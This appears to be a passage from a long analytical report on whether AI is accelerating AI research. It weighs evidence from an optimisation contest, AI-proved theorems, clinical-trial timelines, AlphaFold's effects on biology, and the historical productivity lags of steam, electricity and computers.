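Optimisation matters more than the other fields because AI companies do a lot of it. Most nanoGPT records would have been routine work for someone who trains language models for a living. If publicly available agents had made such work several times faster by the summer of 2026, the speedup should probably have been visible in the contest, so the contest's slow progress is evidence against a large effect from those agents. METR found the result puzzling because it had expected many similar results to follow the work of Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who in January 2026 had improved on the best known results for all five optimisation problems they tried, with a simple model and at trivial cost.

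The evidence against a moderate speed-up inside AI companies is weaker. Their researchers have stronger models and far more chips, and they work on many parts of a model at once, including some that no contest has covered. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, but a doubling would be hard to detect in a contest whose records arrive irregularly. In 2025 the nanoGPT contest went from almost no progress to regular progress, and no one was sure why.

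A steady pace of progress can also occur even as AI contributes more. Improvements take more work as the easy ones run out, so people working without AI should slow down. If contestants keep breaking records at the old rate, either the problem has not become harder or something is offsetting the added difficulty. They could find out which by logging the hours they and their agents spend on each attempt, including the failures.

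The contest's model also has only 124 million adjustable parameters, while the largest commercial models have many thousands of times more. The pace of progress in the contest could therefore stay flat while companies find better ways to train large models, or rise because of tricks that help only small ones.

### What the mathematical results prove

The results of 2026 refute the blanket claim that AI would make no important discovery for years. In April 2025, Patel wrote that he knew of no discovery by a language model. Anyone who took that absence as a sign that models only repeat what they have read should now conclude that models can do more than that, because people cannot find the Riemann proof in anything a model has read.

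Breakthroughs in mathematics are only weak evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because models developed at an ordinary pace might have produced the same theorems. Companies had more chips every year and had learned to train models by rewarding correct answers, and both changes began before AI agents did much research. The breakthroughs are therefore only modestly more likely if AI is speeding up AI research than if it isn't, which means the likelihood ratio is only modestly above 1.

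The formula that Epoch AI uses to relate a model's ability to a question's difficulty suggests that such a sudden run of theorems could occur even if models were improving at a steady rate. Suppose there are 4,000 open problems of equal difficulty, six points above a model's ability, on a scale where the formula's parameter a is 1. The model has a 0.25% chance of solving each one, so it solves about ten. If its ability rises by four points, the chance becomes 12%, and it solves about 480. A model that gained one point every six months would go from ten solutions to 480 in two years without improving any faster. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would make the rise more gradual, but a burst of discoveries still need not mean that AI progress has sped up.

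The timing also doesn't show which explanation is right. Anthropic and OpenAI proved VP ≠ VNP on the same day, which suggests a shared cause. That cause could be their additional chips and similar training methods, or their heavy use of agents in research.

Supporters of the acceleration claim can reply that these successes show abilities that AI research needs. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the proof consists of 175,187 files of code, all of which compiled without errors. A system that can produce and connect so many parts has a skill that any large software project needs, including one to train a new model. Finding an unknown flaw in OpenSSL likewise requires carefully reading unfamiliar code and testing what it does, which is much of what an engineer does when a training run goes wrong.

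The reply is correct but incomplete. The models had exact statements to prove, whereas AI researchers have to decide which questions are worth asking. The agents failed at this when Kirgis and colleagues gave them open-ended research projects. A model proving a theorem also needs chips only for its own reasoning, while AI researchers have to wait for scarce chips to run each experiment.

The reply also concerns the future more than the past. The models that proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 cannot have done the research that produced them, so any AI contribution to that research came from earlier, weaker models. The proof is therefore better evidence that AI will speed up the next round of research than that it sped up the last one.

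## How experiments, trials and approval delay results in medicine and the physical sciences

Computers cannot yet settle whether a new medicine works, unlike the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which volunteers could check on their own machines. The argument that trials and approval delay results is therefore most plausible in medicine, where people have also measured the delays well enough to check it.

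### From target to approval

Most drugs work by binding to a protein in the body, which researchers call the target. Before choosing a target, they need evidence from cells and animals that the protein matters in a disease. Then they look for a molecule that binds to it and test the best candidates for safety. ASPE, a policy office in the US health department, cites an average of 31 months for the stage before human trials and about 95 months, or nearly eight years, for the clinical stage.

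The table covers a drug's development from its first human trial onward. The durations are for 2011 to 2020 and come from *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases*. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* provides the success rates for 2014 to 2023. The participant numbers come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as reproduced in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*.

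| Stage | Main question | Participants | Length | Share that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | 2.3 years | 47% |
| Phase II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | 3.6 years | 28% |
| Phase III | Does it work better than the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 3.3 years | 55% |
| Review | Should the regulator allow it? | None | 1.3 years | 92% |

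Multiplying the four success rates gives 6.7%. A developer therefore needs an average of about 15 candidates in Phase I for each approval, and more than 40 to be 95% sure of getting at least one.

Clinical development took 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 years in 2024 and equal to the previous peak in 2022, according to *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) by Brian O'Dwyer of IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers. He also reports that the time needed to enrol patients rose from 14.9 to 16.3 months.

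### What an observer would see, year by year

Suppose discovery, meaning everything before the first human trial, takes four years, and trials and review take another eight. Suppose AI then cuts discovery to one year and changes nothing else. The next table divides the eight years among the stages in proportion to the durations above, and counts time from the start of the project.

| Milestone | Four-year discovery | One-year discovery |
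|---|---|---|
| First human trial begins | Year 4 | Year 1 |
| Phase I ends | Year 5.8 | Year 2.8 |
| Phase II ends | Year 8.5 | Year 5.5 |
| Phase III ends | Year 11 | Year 8 |
| Approval | Year 12 | Year 9 |

Discovery has become four times faster, but the whole process is only 1.3 times faster because the other stages take as long as before. Fast coding doesn't speed up all of AI research for the same reason. An observer who counts approvals in year three would find none with or without AI, so the count is not evidence either way (the likelihood ratio is 1). The difference cannot show up in approvals until year nine.

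METR estimates that Anthropic's models began improving faster in October 2025. Even if a drug project started that month and benefited immediately, the drug would not be approved until late 2034. The lack of AI-made cures in 2026 is therefore not evidence against the speed-up.

However, a change could appear in the public registers of clinical trials as early as year one. Approval delays can explain a lack of newly approved treatments, but they would not explain why the number of good candidates entering trials had failed to rise, if that were the case.

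Faster discovery also does not guarantee a lasting rise in yearly drug approvals. If laboratories start the same number of projects as before, each drug arrives three years earlier, but yearly approvals rise only temporarily. For a lasting rise, laboratories must produce more or better candidates. Testing more candidates requires more patients, and trials are already slow to enrol them.

### More ideas than scientists can test

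The best data on how far AI has changed scientists' work come from the Google report that Hall described. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, a list of 2,690 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Google and Google DeepMind ran the project with MIT's FutureTech research group, and 15 of the 18 authors list one of the two companies as an affiliation. Google benefits from both main findings, because large time savings advertise its models and a bottleneck in the laboratory explains why those savings have not produced more cures.

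The researchers reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But Hall reports that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output. Someone who saves seven hours and spends a quarter of them on checking keeps about five. In a 40-hour week, that is enough to do about 15% more work, which is useful but far from a doubling. The survey recruited through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

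In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), about 44% of respondents said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their main constraint. In the physical sciences and engineering, the share was closer to a third.

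A backlog of untested ideas supports the argument that testing delays AI's results only if the ideas are good. Suppose a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a year and one in ten is right. If AI raises the number of ideas from 20 to 200, the laboratory still makes one discovery a year. It makes three only if AI also helps it pick hypotheses that are right three times in ten. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects that many are worth testing. About half of the researchers said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects, which might succeed more often but teach less. A laboratory could measure the quality of AI's suggestions by mixing them with those of its own staff, testing a random sample of both and comparing the share of each that proves correct.

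Other companies' records also show that scientists use AI mostly for work outside the laboratory. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analysed 207,000 research sessions. Scientists used Claude mainly to analyse data and write, and hardly at all for physical tasks, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026). In Anthropic's scenarios, present models could double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every non-physical step could raise it 15- or 16-fold. Anthropic presents these figures as results of its assumptions, not as forecasts. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that reading and writing made up more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages to ChatGPT. Even so, 98% of respondents to their survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

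Testing can delay results even when no regulator is involved. An engineer who wants to know whether a new battery material survives 1,000 charges has to charge and discharge it 1,000 times. At two hours for each charge and two for each discharge, that takes five and a half months. A bigger laboratory can test 50 materials at once, which shortens the backlog, but each test still takes just as long. If the engineer needs the first result to design the next material, ten rounds take more than four years. Harsher test conditions can sometimes replace years of normal wear, but then someone has to show that the faster test gives the right answer.

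### What happened after AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of small molecules that fold into complicated shapes, which largely determine what the proteins do. Finding a protein's shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. In late 2020 Google DeepMind presented AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts these shapes almost as accurately as experiments do. Its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind released hundreds of thousands of predictions in July 2021. Because the release was sudden and has a clear date, researchers can follow its effects from one field to the next.

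Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that scientists kept solving protein structures by experiment at almost the same rate after AlphaFold's release, using its predictions as starting points. By early 2024, AlphaFold supplied more than half of the starting models that researchers reported for proteins with no close relative of known shape.

To measure the effect on other research, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose shape was unknown before AlphaFold with those whose shape was already known. The predictions added a lot of information about the first group and little about the second. Papers on the first group, excluding those that reported structures, rose by 16% to 25% relative to the second, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. This shows a change in what scientists study, but not that they did more research in total. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions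 and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, likewise found that a long decline in the study of novel proteins stopped after the release.

Hill and Stein found no clear effect on drug development. They counted published tests of whether possible drugs bind to each protein, one of the first steps in finding a medicine. In the three years after the release, tests on newly predicted proteins rose by only about 2% relative to tests on other proteins. But the margin of error runs from a 22% fall to a 34% rise, so drug testing could have grown as much as basic research did. Companies also keep many of their tests private.

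| Step | Evidence | Time after July 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| New experiments | Predictions widely used as starting points | Under 3 years |
| Basic research | Up 35% to 40% on newly predicted proteins | About 3 years |
| Early drug tests | No clear change | About 3 years |
| Patents | 607 linked directly to AlphaFold 2 | Under 4 years |
| Approved drugs | None that AI discovered or designed | Over 5 years |

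The patent count comes from *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2* (Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, 2025). The study found that papers building on AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as ordinary structural biology papers to be cited in clinical articles, but that the researchers who wrote them gained no such advantage. Patents also cited this work more often, though other leading advances in the field had similar effects. The Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* calls the overall effect on applied innovation "moderate and mixed".

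Ampudia Vicente and Richardson also report that scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45% to 49% more experimental structures. This result and the flat total that Hill and Stein found can both be true if the most active laboratories adopted the tool first, which Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge they cannot rule out.

Both sides can cite this history. A prizewinning advance went three years without a clear effect on even the earliest drug tests, as people who appeal to delay would expect. But much of a speed-up can also be lost between fields. Predicting a protein's shape became almost effortless, yet research on the affected proteins grew by well under half. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists first have to learn what these proteins do in the body. If they are right, drug tests should increase after the basic research does. If the tests still have not increased by 2028,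 that explanation will be much harder to believe.

### Drugs and proteins that AI helped to design

As of October 2026, no drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Zasocitinib is the closest, with a decision due in early 2027. At least two earlier candidates have failed, one in Phase I and one in Phase II. Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed, because its discoverer, Nimbus, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Approval would show that such methods can lead to a medicine, but either decision would reveal almost nothing about whether AI is speeding up AI research, since Nimbus found the molecule years before AI agents did much research.

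Trial success rates offer earlier evidence. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* that small companies' drug programmes that used AI had a 75% success rate in Phase I over the latest three years, well above the rate for similar programmes without AI. If that rate held and success rates in later stages stayed at the averages given earlier, about 10.6% of candidates would win approval instead of 6.7%.

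Caution is warranted because the sample is small and success rates across the whole industry have not changed. In Phase II, where a drug first has to show that it works, programmes with AI did no better than the rest. Phase I mainly tests safety, and according to Norstella, drugs across the industry passed it more than 75% of the time in 2006–08, without modern AI. Most of the programmes in Roland's comparison used AI to design a molecule for a known target. Better molecules could make drugs safer without improving the choice of target, which would explain a gain in Phase I and none in Phase II.

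General-purpose models have started to design proteins. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its models could design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task that usually requires specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to five targets, though specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News's *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (November 2026).

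At that rate, a laboratory that tests 100 designs can expect about 11 to bind, so it can find candidates quickly even though most designs fail. But a protein that binds in a test tube may break down in the blood, never reach the right tissue or provoke the immune system. OpenAI's result falls in the first year of the timeline, which leaves eight more years.

### How much of the delay could disappear

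Eight years is a historical average, and some drugs have taken much less time. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccine for emergency use that December. Developers overlapped some trial phases, governments paid for factories before anyone knew the results, and the virus was so common that differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people appeared within months. The vaccines also drew on years of earlier research. Few drugs will have all these advantages, but the case shows that a trial doesn't have to take most of a decade.

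Ordinary programmes can save time too. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that drugs with accelerated approval, which allows a decision based on early signs of benefit, finish development about three years sooner. Based on a trial in the nerve disease ALS, *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* assumes that a combined Phase II and III trial takes 37 months, compared with 6.7 years for two separate trials. In the worked example, where those two phases take a little over five years, a 37-month trial would move the first approval from year nine to just before year seven.

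Regulatory review is a smaller part of the wait. *Merck wins first approval of a PCSK9 cholesterol pill* (Fidler, 2026) describes how a controversial FDA voucher programme led to a speedy approval in July. But review takes only about 1.3 of the 10.5 years between the first human trial and approval, so even an instant decision would save about an eighth of that time.

AI could shorten trials indirectly by producing drugs that work better. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many. At the current pace, an enrolment period of 16.3 months would shrink to about four. But however well a drug works, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one patient in 1,000. Two years of follow-up would also miss any harm that takes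 five years to appear.

Automated laboratories could help at the start of the process. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that they are still mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, that animal work is much harder to automate, and that the laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. Over the next few years, they will probably help chemistry and materials science more than medicine.

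On average, development became slower in 2025 even though better trial designs already existed, and the gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). O'Dwyer thinks AI could shorten these gaps by helping companies prepare for the next trial sooner.

### Amodei's compressed century

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Those five to ten years begin only once "powerful AI" exists, which he defines as systems more capable than Nobel prizewinners in most fields and running in millions of copies. He thought this could happen as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

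Amodei forecast roughly a tenfold acceleration rather than a hundredfold one because he did not expect intelligence alone to remove every obstacle. He wrote that cells and animals grow at their own speed, useful data may be missing, some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and people's habits slow things down. He argued that trials take so long partly because most drugs barely work, and cited the Covid-19 vaccines as an example of how quickly a very effective product can pass.

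Amodei's forecast includes the elimination of most cancer, which laboratory discoveries alone cannot achieve. If trials and review still took eight years, the first medicines would arrive near the end of his five to ten years, leaving almost no time for later ones to build on them. Anyone who accepts the forecast therefore has to expect trials to become much shorter, and cannot also explain a lack of cures by assuming that trials will stay as long as they are today. Development times lengthened in 2025, which counts slightly against the forecast, although the period it covers may not have begun by then.

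### Signals that should appear before any approval

If delay explains the lack of cures, the drugs entering trials should change first. In the worked example, a project that began in October 2025 would enter Phase I in late 2026, so a large effect should be visible in trial registers by 2028. The starting point is low, since the IQVIA Institute found that trial starts in most areas of medicine fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. But the number of trials can also rise because excited investors fund weak candidates, so the time from choosing a target to treating the first patient would be a better measure.

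Phase I results would follow in mid-2028. They can show whether AI makes drugs safer, but a high Phase I success rate is little evidence that the drugs cure disease.

Phase II is the strongest early test, because it has the lowest success rate and depends on having chosen the right target. If AI doubled the success rate from 28% to 56%, about 22 completed programmes would give an 80% chance of detecting the change, by a standard statistical calculation. Detecting an increase to 42% with the same reliability would take about 85. Programmes that began in October 2025 would finish Phase II around spring 2031, more than three years before the first approval. If 85 of them had finished by then and only 28% had succeeded, a defender could no longer say that AI finds better drugs, only that it finds them sooner.

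## How long steam, electricity and computers took to raise productivity

Clinical trials can explain a shortage of new medicines, but most offices and factories don't need a regulator's permission to use AI, so a small effect on national productivity needs a different explanation. People who attribute it to delay usually cite economic history. Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (where GPT means general purpose technology) argues that steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have a large effect because firms first had to reorganise their work and invest in other things.

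### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but for the next 60 years steam added almost nothing to British productivity growth. *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2003) measured steam's contribution by adding the effect of workers having more steam power to the effect of each unit of power becoming cheaper.

In Britain, steam power per worker grew by 3.9% a year from 1870 to 1910, and income from steam engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives 0.09 percentage points of growth a year. The annual cost of one horsepower also fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. With 9.66 million horsepower in use, this saved about £38 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over 40 years, the saving adds another 0.05 points a year. Crafts made similar estimates for earlier periods and for railways.

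| Period | Engines in mines and factories | Railways | Total (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

Even at its peak, steam added less than 0.4 percentage points a year to British growth, when output was growing by about 2.4% a year. A technology that doubled a country's growth rate would therefore have a larger effect than steam ever did. The estimates leave out indirect benefits, such as larger factories in bigger towns, but Crafts thinks these also came mostly after 1850.

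Steam was slow to raise productivity mainly because early engines worked at low pressure and burned so much coal that water power remained the better choice for many businesses. Many mill owners therefore had good reason to keep their water wheels. Steam did not catch up with water as a source of power until 1830, when engines made up about 1.5% of Britain's capital. High-pressure engines needed less coal but stronger boilers, and they were not profitable in textile mills until the early 1840s. By the middle of the century, a good engine used 60% less coal than Watt's for the same power.

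### Electricity

Thomas Edison produced a practical light bulb in 1879 and began to sell electric power in 1882. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David asked why electricity did not raise American productivity until the 1920s. He found that in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery (quoted in Pethokoukis, 2023, *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*). The motors' share reached 25% in 1909, 53% in 1919 and 78% in 1929, according to *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983).

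Before electric motors, Devine writes, most steam-powered factories used one large engine to turn metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of every floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. Finally, they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts, but this did not become the usual arrangement until after the First World War.

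The main benefit of electric driving was higher output rather than lower energy use. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but energy was at most about 3% of production costs, so the saving was worth less than 1% of those costs. With a motor on each machine, owners could arrange the machines in the order of the work and run cranes through the space that the shafts had blocked. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers who had adopted electric driving. Many had raised output by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

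Yet national productivity took almost 20 more years to respond. David's main explanation is that the old factories still worked. An owner who had already paid for a shaft-driven factory could compete with a better new one as long as the old factory's running costs stayed below the new one's full cost, including construction. Suppliers were also slow to change. Devine reports that in 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products to run on individual motors. Architects and engineers had to learn how to design the new factories, and cheap electricity from power companies became widely available only after about 1914. *Gains from factory electrification* (2025), a study of North Carolina factories between 1905 and 1926, adds that many did not electrify even though the gains were large, and points to a lack of finance and infrastructure as the reason.

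David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries. Electricity was one cause, and higher wages were another. War and then new laws had ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier, which gave employers a new reason to get more from each worker. The date of the surge therefore depended partly on immigration policy, and nobody could have predicted it in 1900 from the technology alone.

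### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American output per hour grew by 3.4% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.2% a year from 1979 to 1997, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*. Growth picked up in the mid-1990s and stayed high until about 2004.

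The economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel measured how much of this growth came from computers, software and telecoms equipment. The table gives their figures for American businesses outside farming, in percentage points a year, as Crafts reproduces them in his 2003 paper.

| Source of growth in output per hour | 1974–90 | 1991–95 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses had more computing equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
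| The computing industry became more efficient | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Everything else | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing accounts for the whole acceleration in productivity growth after 1995, because growth from everything else hardly changed. It also supplied half of the growth in 1974–90, the period that puzzled Solow. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, also found that computing's contribution was already fairly large before 1995. Overall growth was low because other sources of growth had weakened. Low overall growth can therefore hide a real contribution from a new technology.

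The figures have two weaknesses as a reason to be patient with AI. First, the method assumes that computers earned their owners a normal return, so it can't prove that businesses spent their money well, and it also can't show what they would have bought instead. Second, more than two fifths of computing's contribution in 1996–2001 came from improvements within the computing industry itself. The equivalent for AI would be cheaper or better AI, which is not an outside breakthrough. In the rest of the economy, total factor productivity grew slightly more slowly after 1995 than in the five years before.

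Computers had little effect at first partly because businesses owned few of them. Pethokoukis adds that the largest gains could come only after the internet and online commerce arrived and firms learned how to use them. National statistics may also have understated the early gains by leaving out much of what firms invested in reorganisation.

The gains from the surge could have lasted after it ended in about 2004. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb to distinguish a higher level of productivity from faster growth. As people adopted light bulbs, productivity grew faster for a while. Once nearly everyone had them, growth returned to its old rate, but output per hour stayed higher than it would have been without them.

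### When to start counting

The length of each delay depends on when you start counting, and each technology has several possible starting dates. In the next table, each delay ends when the technology's contribution to productivity began to rise sharply, which was 1850 for steam, 1919 for electricity and 1995 for computers.

| Technology | Starting date | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Thomas Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 138 years |
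| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 81 years |
| Steam | First major railway, 1830 | 20 years |
| Electricity | Edison's light bulb, 1879 | 40 years |
| Electricity | First motor in a factory, 1883 | 36 years |
| Electricity | Motors supply a quarter of factory power, 1909 | 10 years |
| Computers | First commercial computers, about 1951 | 44 years |
| Computers | Intel's first microprocessor, 1971 | 24 years |
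| Computers | IBM's personal computer, 1981 | 14 years |

The end date is also a matter of choice. In 2003 Crafts put steam's delay at about 80 years, but in *Steam as a general purpose technology* (2004) he counted to the peak of its effect and got about 100. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the delays in the table would put AI's productivity surge anywhere between 2032 and 2160, and someone free to choose the start date afterwards could defend almost any wait.

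The cause of each delay matters more here than its length. The University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarises later work by Crafts, lists three causes: the technology improves gradually, the equipment gets cheaper gradually, and firms need time to reorganise. Faster AI research should shorten the first two delays, because it makes models better and cheaper. It would do much less to shorten the third, which comes from obstacles such as old buildings and untrained managers. People who believe that AI research has sped up can therefore cite electricity as a precedent more consistently than steam, because most of the wait with steam was for a better engine.

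The three histories also describe the arrival of a new technology, whereas AI research acceleration is a faster improvement in one that many firms already use. A later improvement in steam engines is a closer comparison. After high-pressure engines became worthwhile in textile mills in the early 1840s, the contribution of engines in mines and factories to productivity growth tripled, from 0.04 percentage points a year in 1830–50 to 0.12 in 1850–70. The increase took perhaps 10 to 20 years to appear, far less than the 81 years from Watt's patent, probably in part because many businesses already knew how to use an engine.

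### Differences between countries

A technology that works in one country may take much longer to spread in another. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared electricity use per factory worker in five countries. Britain, France, Germany and Japan were about 15 years behind the United States, although the technology was no secret. In the early 1920s they were roughly at the American level of 1907, and in the mid-1930s they were at the American level of 1920. Price was one reason, as British manufacturers in the mid-1930s paid around 50% more for electricity than American ones.

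In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. Some of this shortening may arise because the data ended in 2003. A technology invented in 1983 could show a delay of at most 20 years, because any country that took longer had not yet adopted it.

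Earlier adoption also does not prove that productivity gains come sooner. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, found that steam, electricity and computers all had large effects after a delay, and that the delay was substantial for the first two. But if the delay for computers is counted from 1951, they took slightly longer than electricity. Three cases cannot establish a trend when the length of each delay depends on the starting date chosen.

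### Does the standard story fit the data?

The standard view is that a general purpose technology brings slow growth at first and a surge later. *General purpose technologies* (Jovanovic and Rousseau, 2005) found some support for this in the United States, where productivity growth tended to be lower during the spread of electricity (1894–1930) and of computers (from 1971) than in other periods.

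Ristuccia and Solomou tested whether electricity brought a productivity surge elsewhere. The four countries that followed the United States took up electricity at a similar pace, but their productivity growth differed. In Britain and Japan, growth in factory output per hour sped up over the 1920s and 1930s. In France it sped up in the 1920s and then stalled, and in Germany there was no clear change. Their earlier paper, *Electricity diffusion and Trend Acceleration in Inter-War Manufacturing Productivity* (2002), was more favourable to the idea. It covered the same countries except France and linked electricity to faster growth in all but Germany.

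They also compared 108 British industries between 1930 and 1935. The correlation between growth in electricity use per worker and growth in output per worker was only 0.22, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. Defenders of the standard story can answer that five years is too short, and that buying more electricity is not the same as redesigning a factory. These objections are reasonable, but they make the story harder to test.

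A rough calculation suggests that electricity explains only part of the American surge as well. Motors supplied 78% of factory power. If every factory that used them in 1929 had gained 25% in output during the 1920s, in line with Crocker's reports, total factor productivity in manufacturing would have risen by about 20%. It rose by 76%, according to the figures David and Wright use. Later factories may have gained more than those of 1901, but higher wages, the assembly line and other inventions probably caused much of the rise.

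In *A Great Leap Forward* (2011), the economic historian Alexander Field argues that America's capacity to produce grew rapidly between 1929 and 1941, despite mass unemployment, mainly because firms used labour and capital more efficiently. Electric motors already drove most factory machinery by 1929, so their spread could hardly have been the main cause. Field accepts that electricity helped manufacturing in the 1920s but credits a wider range of innovations for growth over the 1920s and 1930s together. He also doubts that "general purpose technology" is a useful category. Only steam, electricity and computing appeared on all 11 published lists of such technologies that he compared.

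Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, reply that critics have tested a prediction that only the early theories made. They define a general purpose technology by features such as its many uses, its lack of close substitutes and the inventions it makes possible. A technology with these features might cause a productivity slowdown, a surge or neither. This reply defends the concept but weakens the historical case for patience with AI, because calling AI a general purpose technology would then give no reason to expect a surge after 20 or 40 years.

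### Technologies that never delivered

Steam, electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded, so anyone who studies only them will find that every long wait ended well. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the features of a general purpose technology but have not transformed the economy because engineers have not made them efficient enough for wide use.

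Suppose that 30 of every 100 promising technologies eventually raise national productivity, and that half of those 30 take more than 20 years. These numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real share of failures. After 20 years, 85 of the 100 technologies have shown no effect, and 15 of those 85 eventually will, so each has about an 18% chance of success. A historian who looked only at the successes would see the 15 slow ones and conclude that a promising technology always raises productivity if given enough time.

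The histories help estimate how likely a long wait is for a technology that will succeed, but that is only half of the problem. To estimate the other half, researchers would have to start with lists of candidate technologies made before the results were known. By the late 1990s, for example, writers had named nanotechnology and biotechnology. Counting how many technologies on such lists later raised productivity, and when, would give a fairer picture than three famous successes.

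Unlike fuel cells, AI is already widely used, with more than a billion users. But that does not guarantee a large effect on output.

### Inventions appeared long before the statistics moved

People could see all three inventions at work long before measured productivity rose. Newcomen's engines pumped water out of mines from 1712, and passengers could ride a steam train between Liverpool and Manchester in 1830. Electric streetcars began regular service in Richmond, Virginia, in 1888, three decades before the surge in manufacturing productivity, and by 1902 they had replaced nearly all horse-drawn lines in American cities. Solow likewise saw computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

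Some of the productivity gains were visible early too. According to an article on the History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. That is fair for the economy as a whole, but Crocker was already collecting reports of large gains in individual factories. If motors drove 5% of factory machinery in 1899 and raised output there by 25%, they raised total factory output by only about 1.25%. Spread over the 16 years since the first factory motor, that is less than 0.1% a year, too little for statisticians of the time to detect.

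Crocker's reports deserve some caution, because he was an enthusiast and the manufacturers made their own estimates. Still, the order of events is clear: people could see working products within a few years of Edison's light bulb and large gains in some factories within about 20 years, but the gains took 40 years to appear in national productivity figures.

It would have been wrong to dismiss electricity in 1900 because of the national statistics, since electric street lights were already a useful new product. The history of electricity is therefore a good reason not to read much into flat national productivity in 2026, but it is a poor excuse for a lack of inventions or of firms that can show large gains.

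## How investment in reorganisation hides early gains from the statistics

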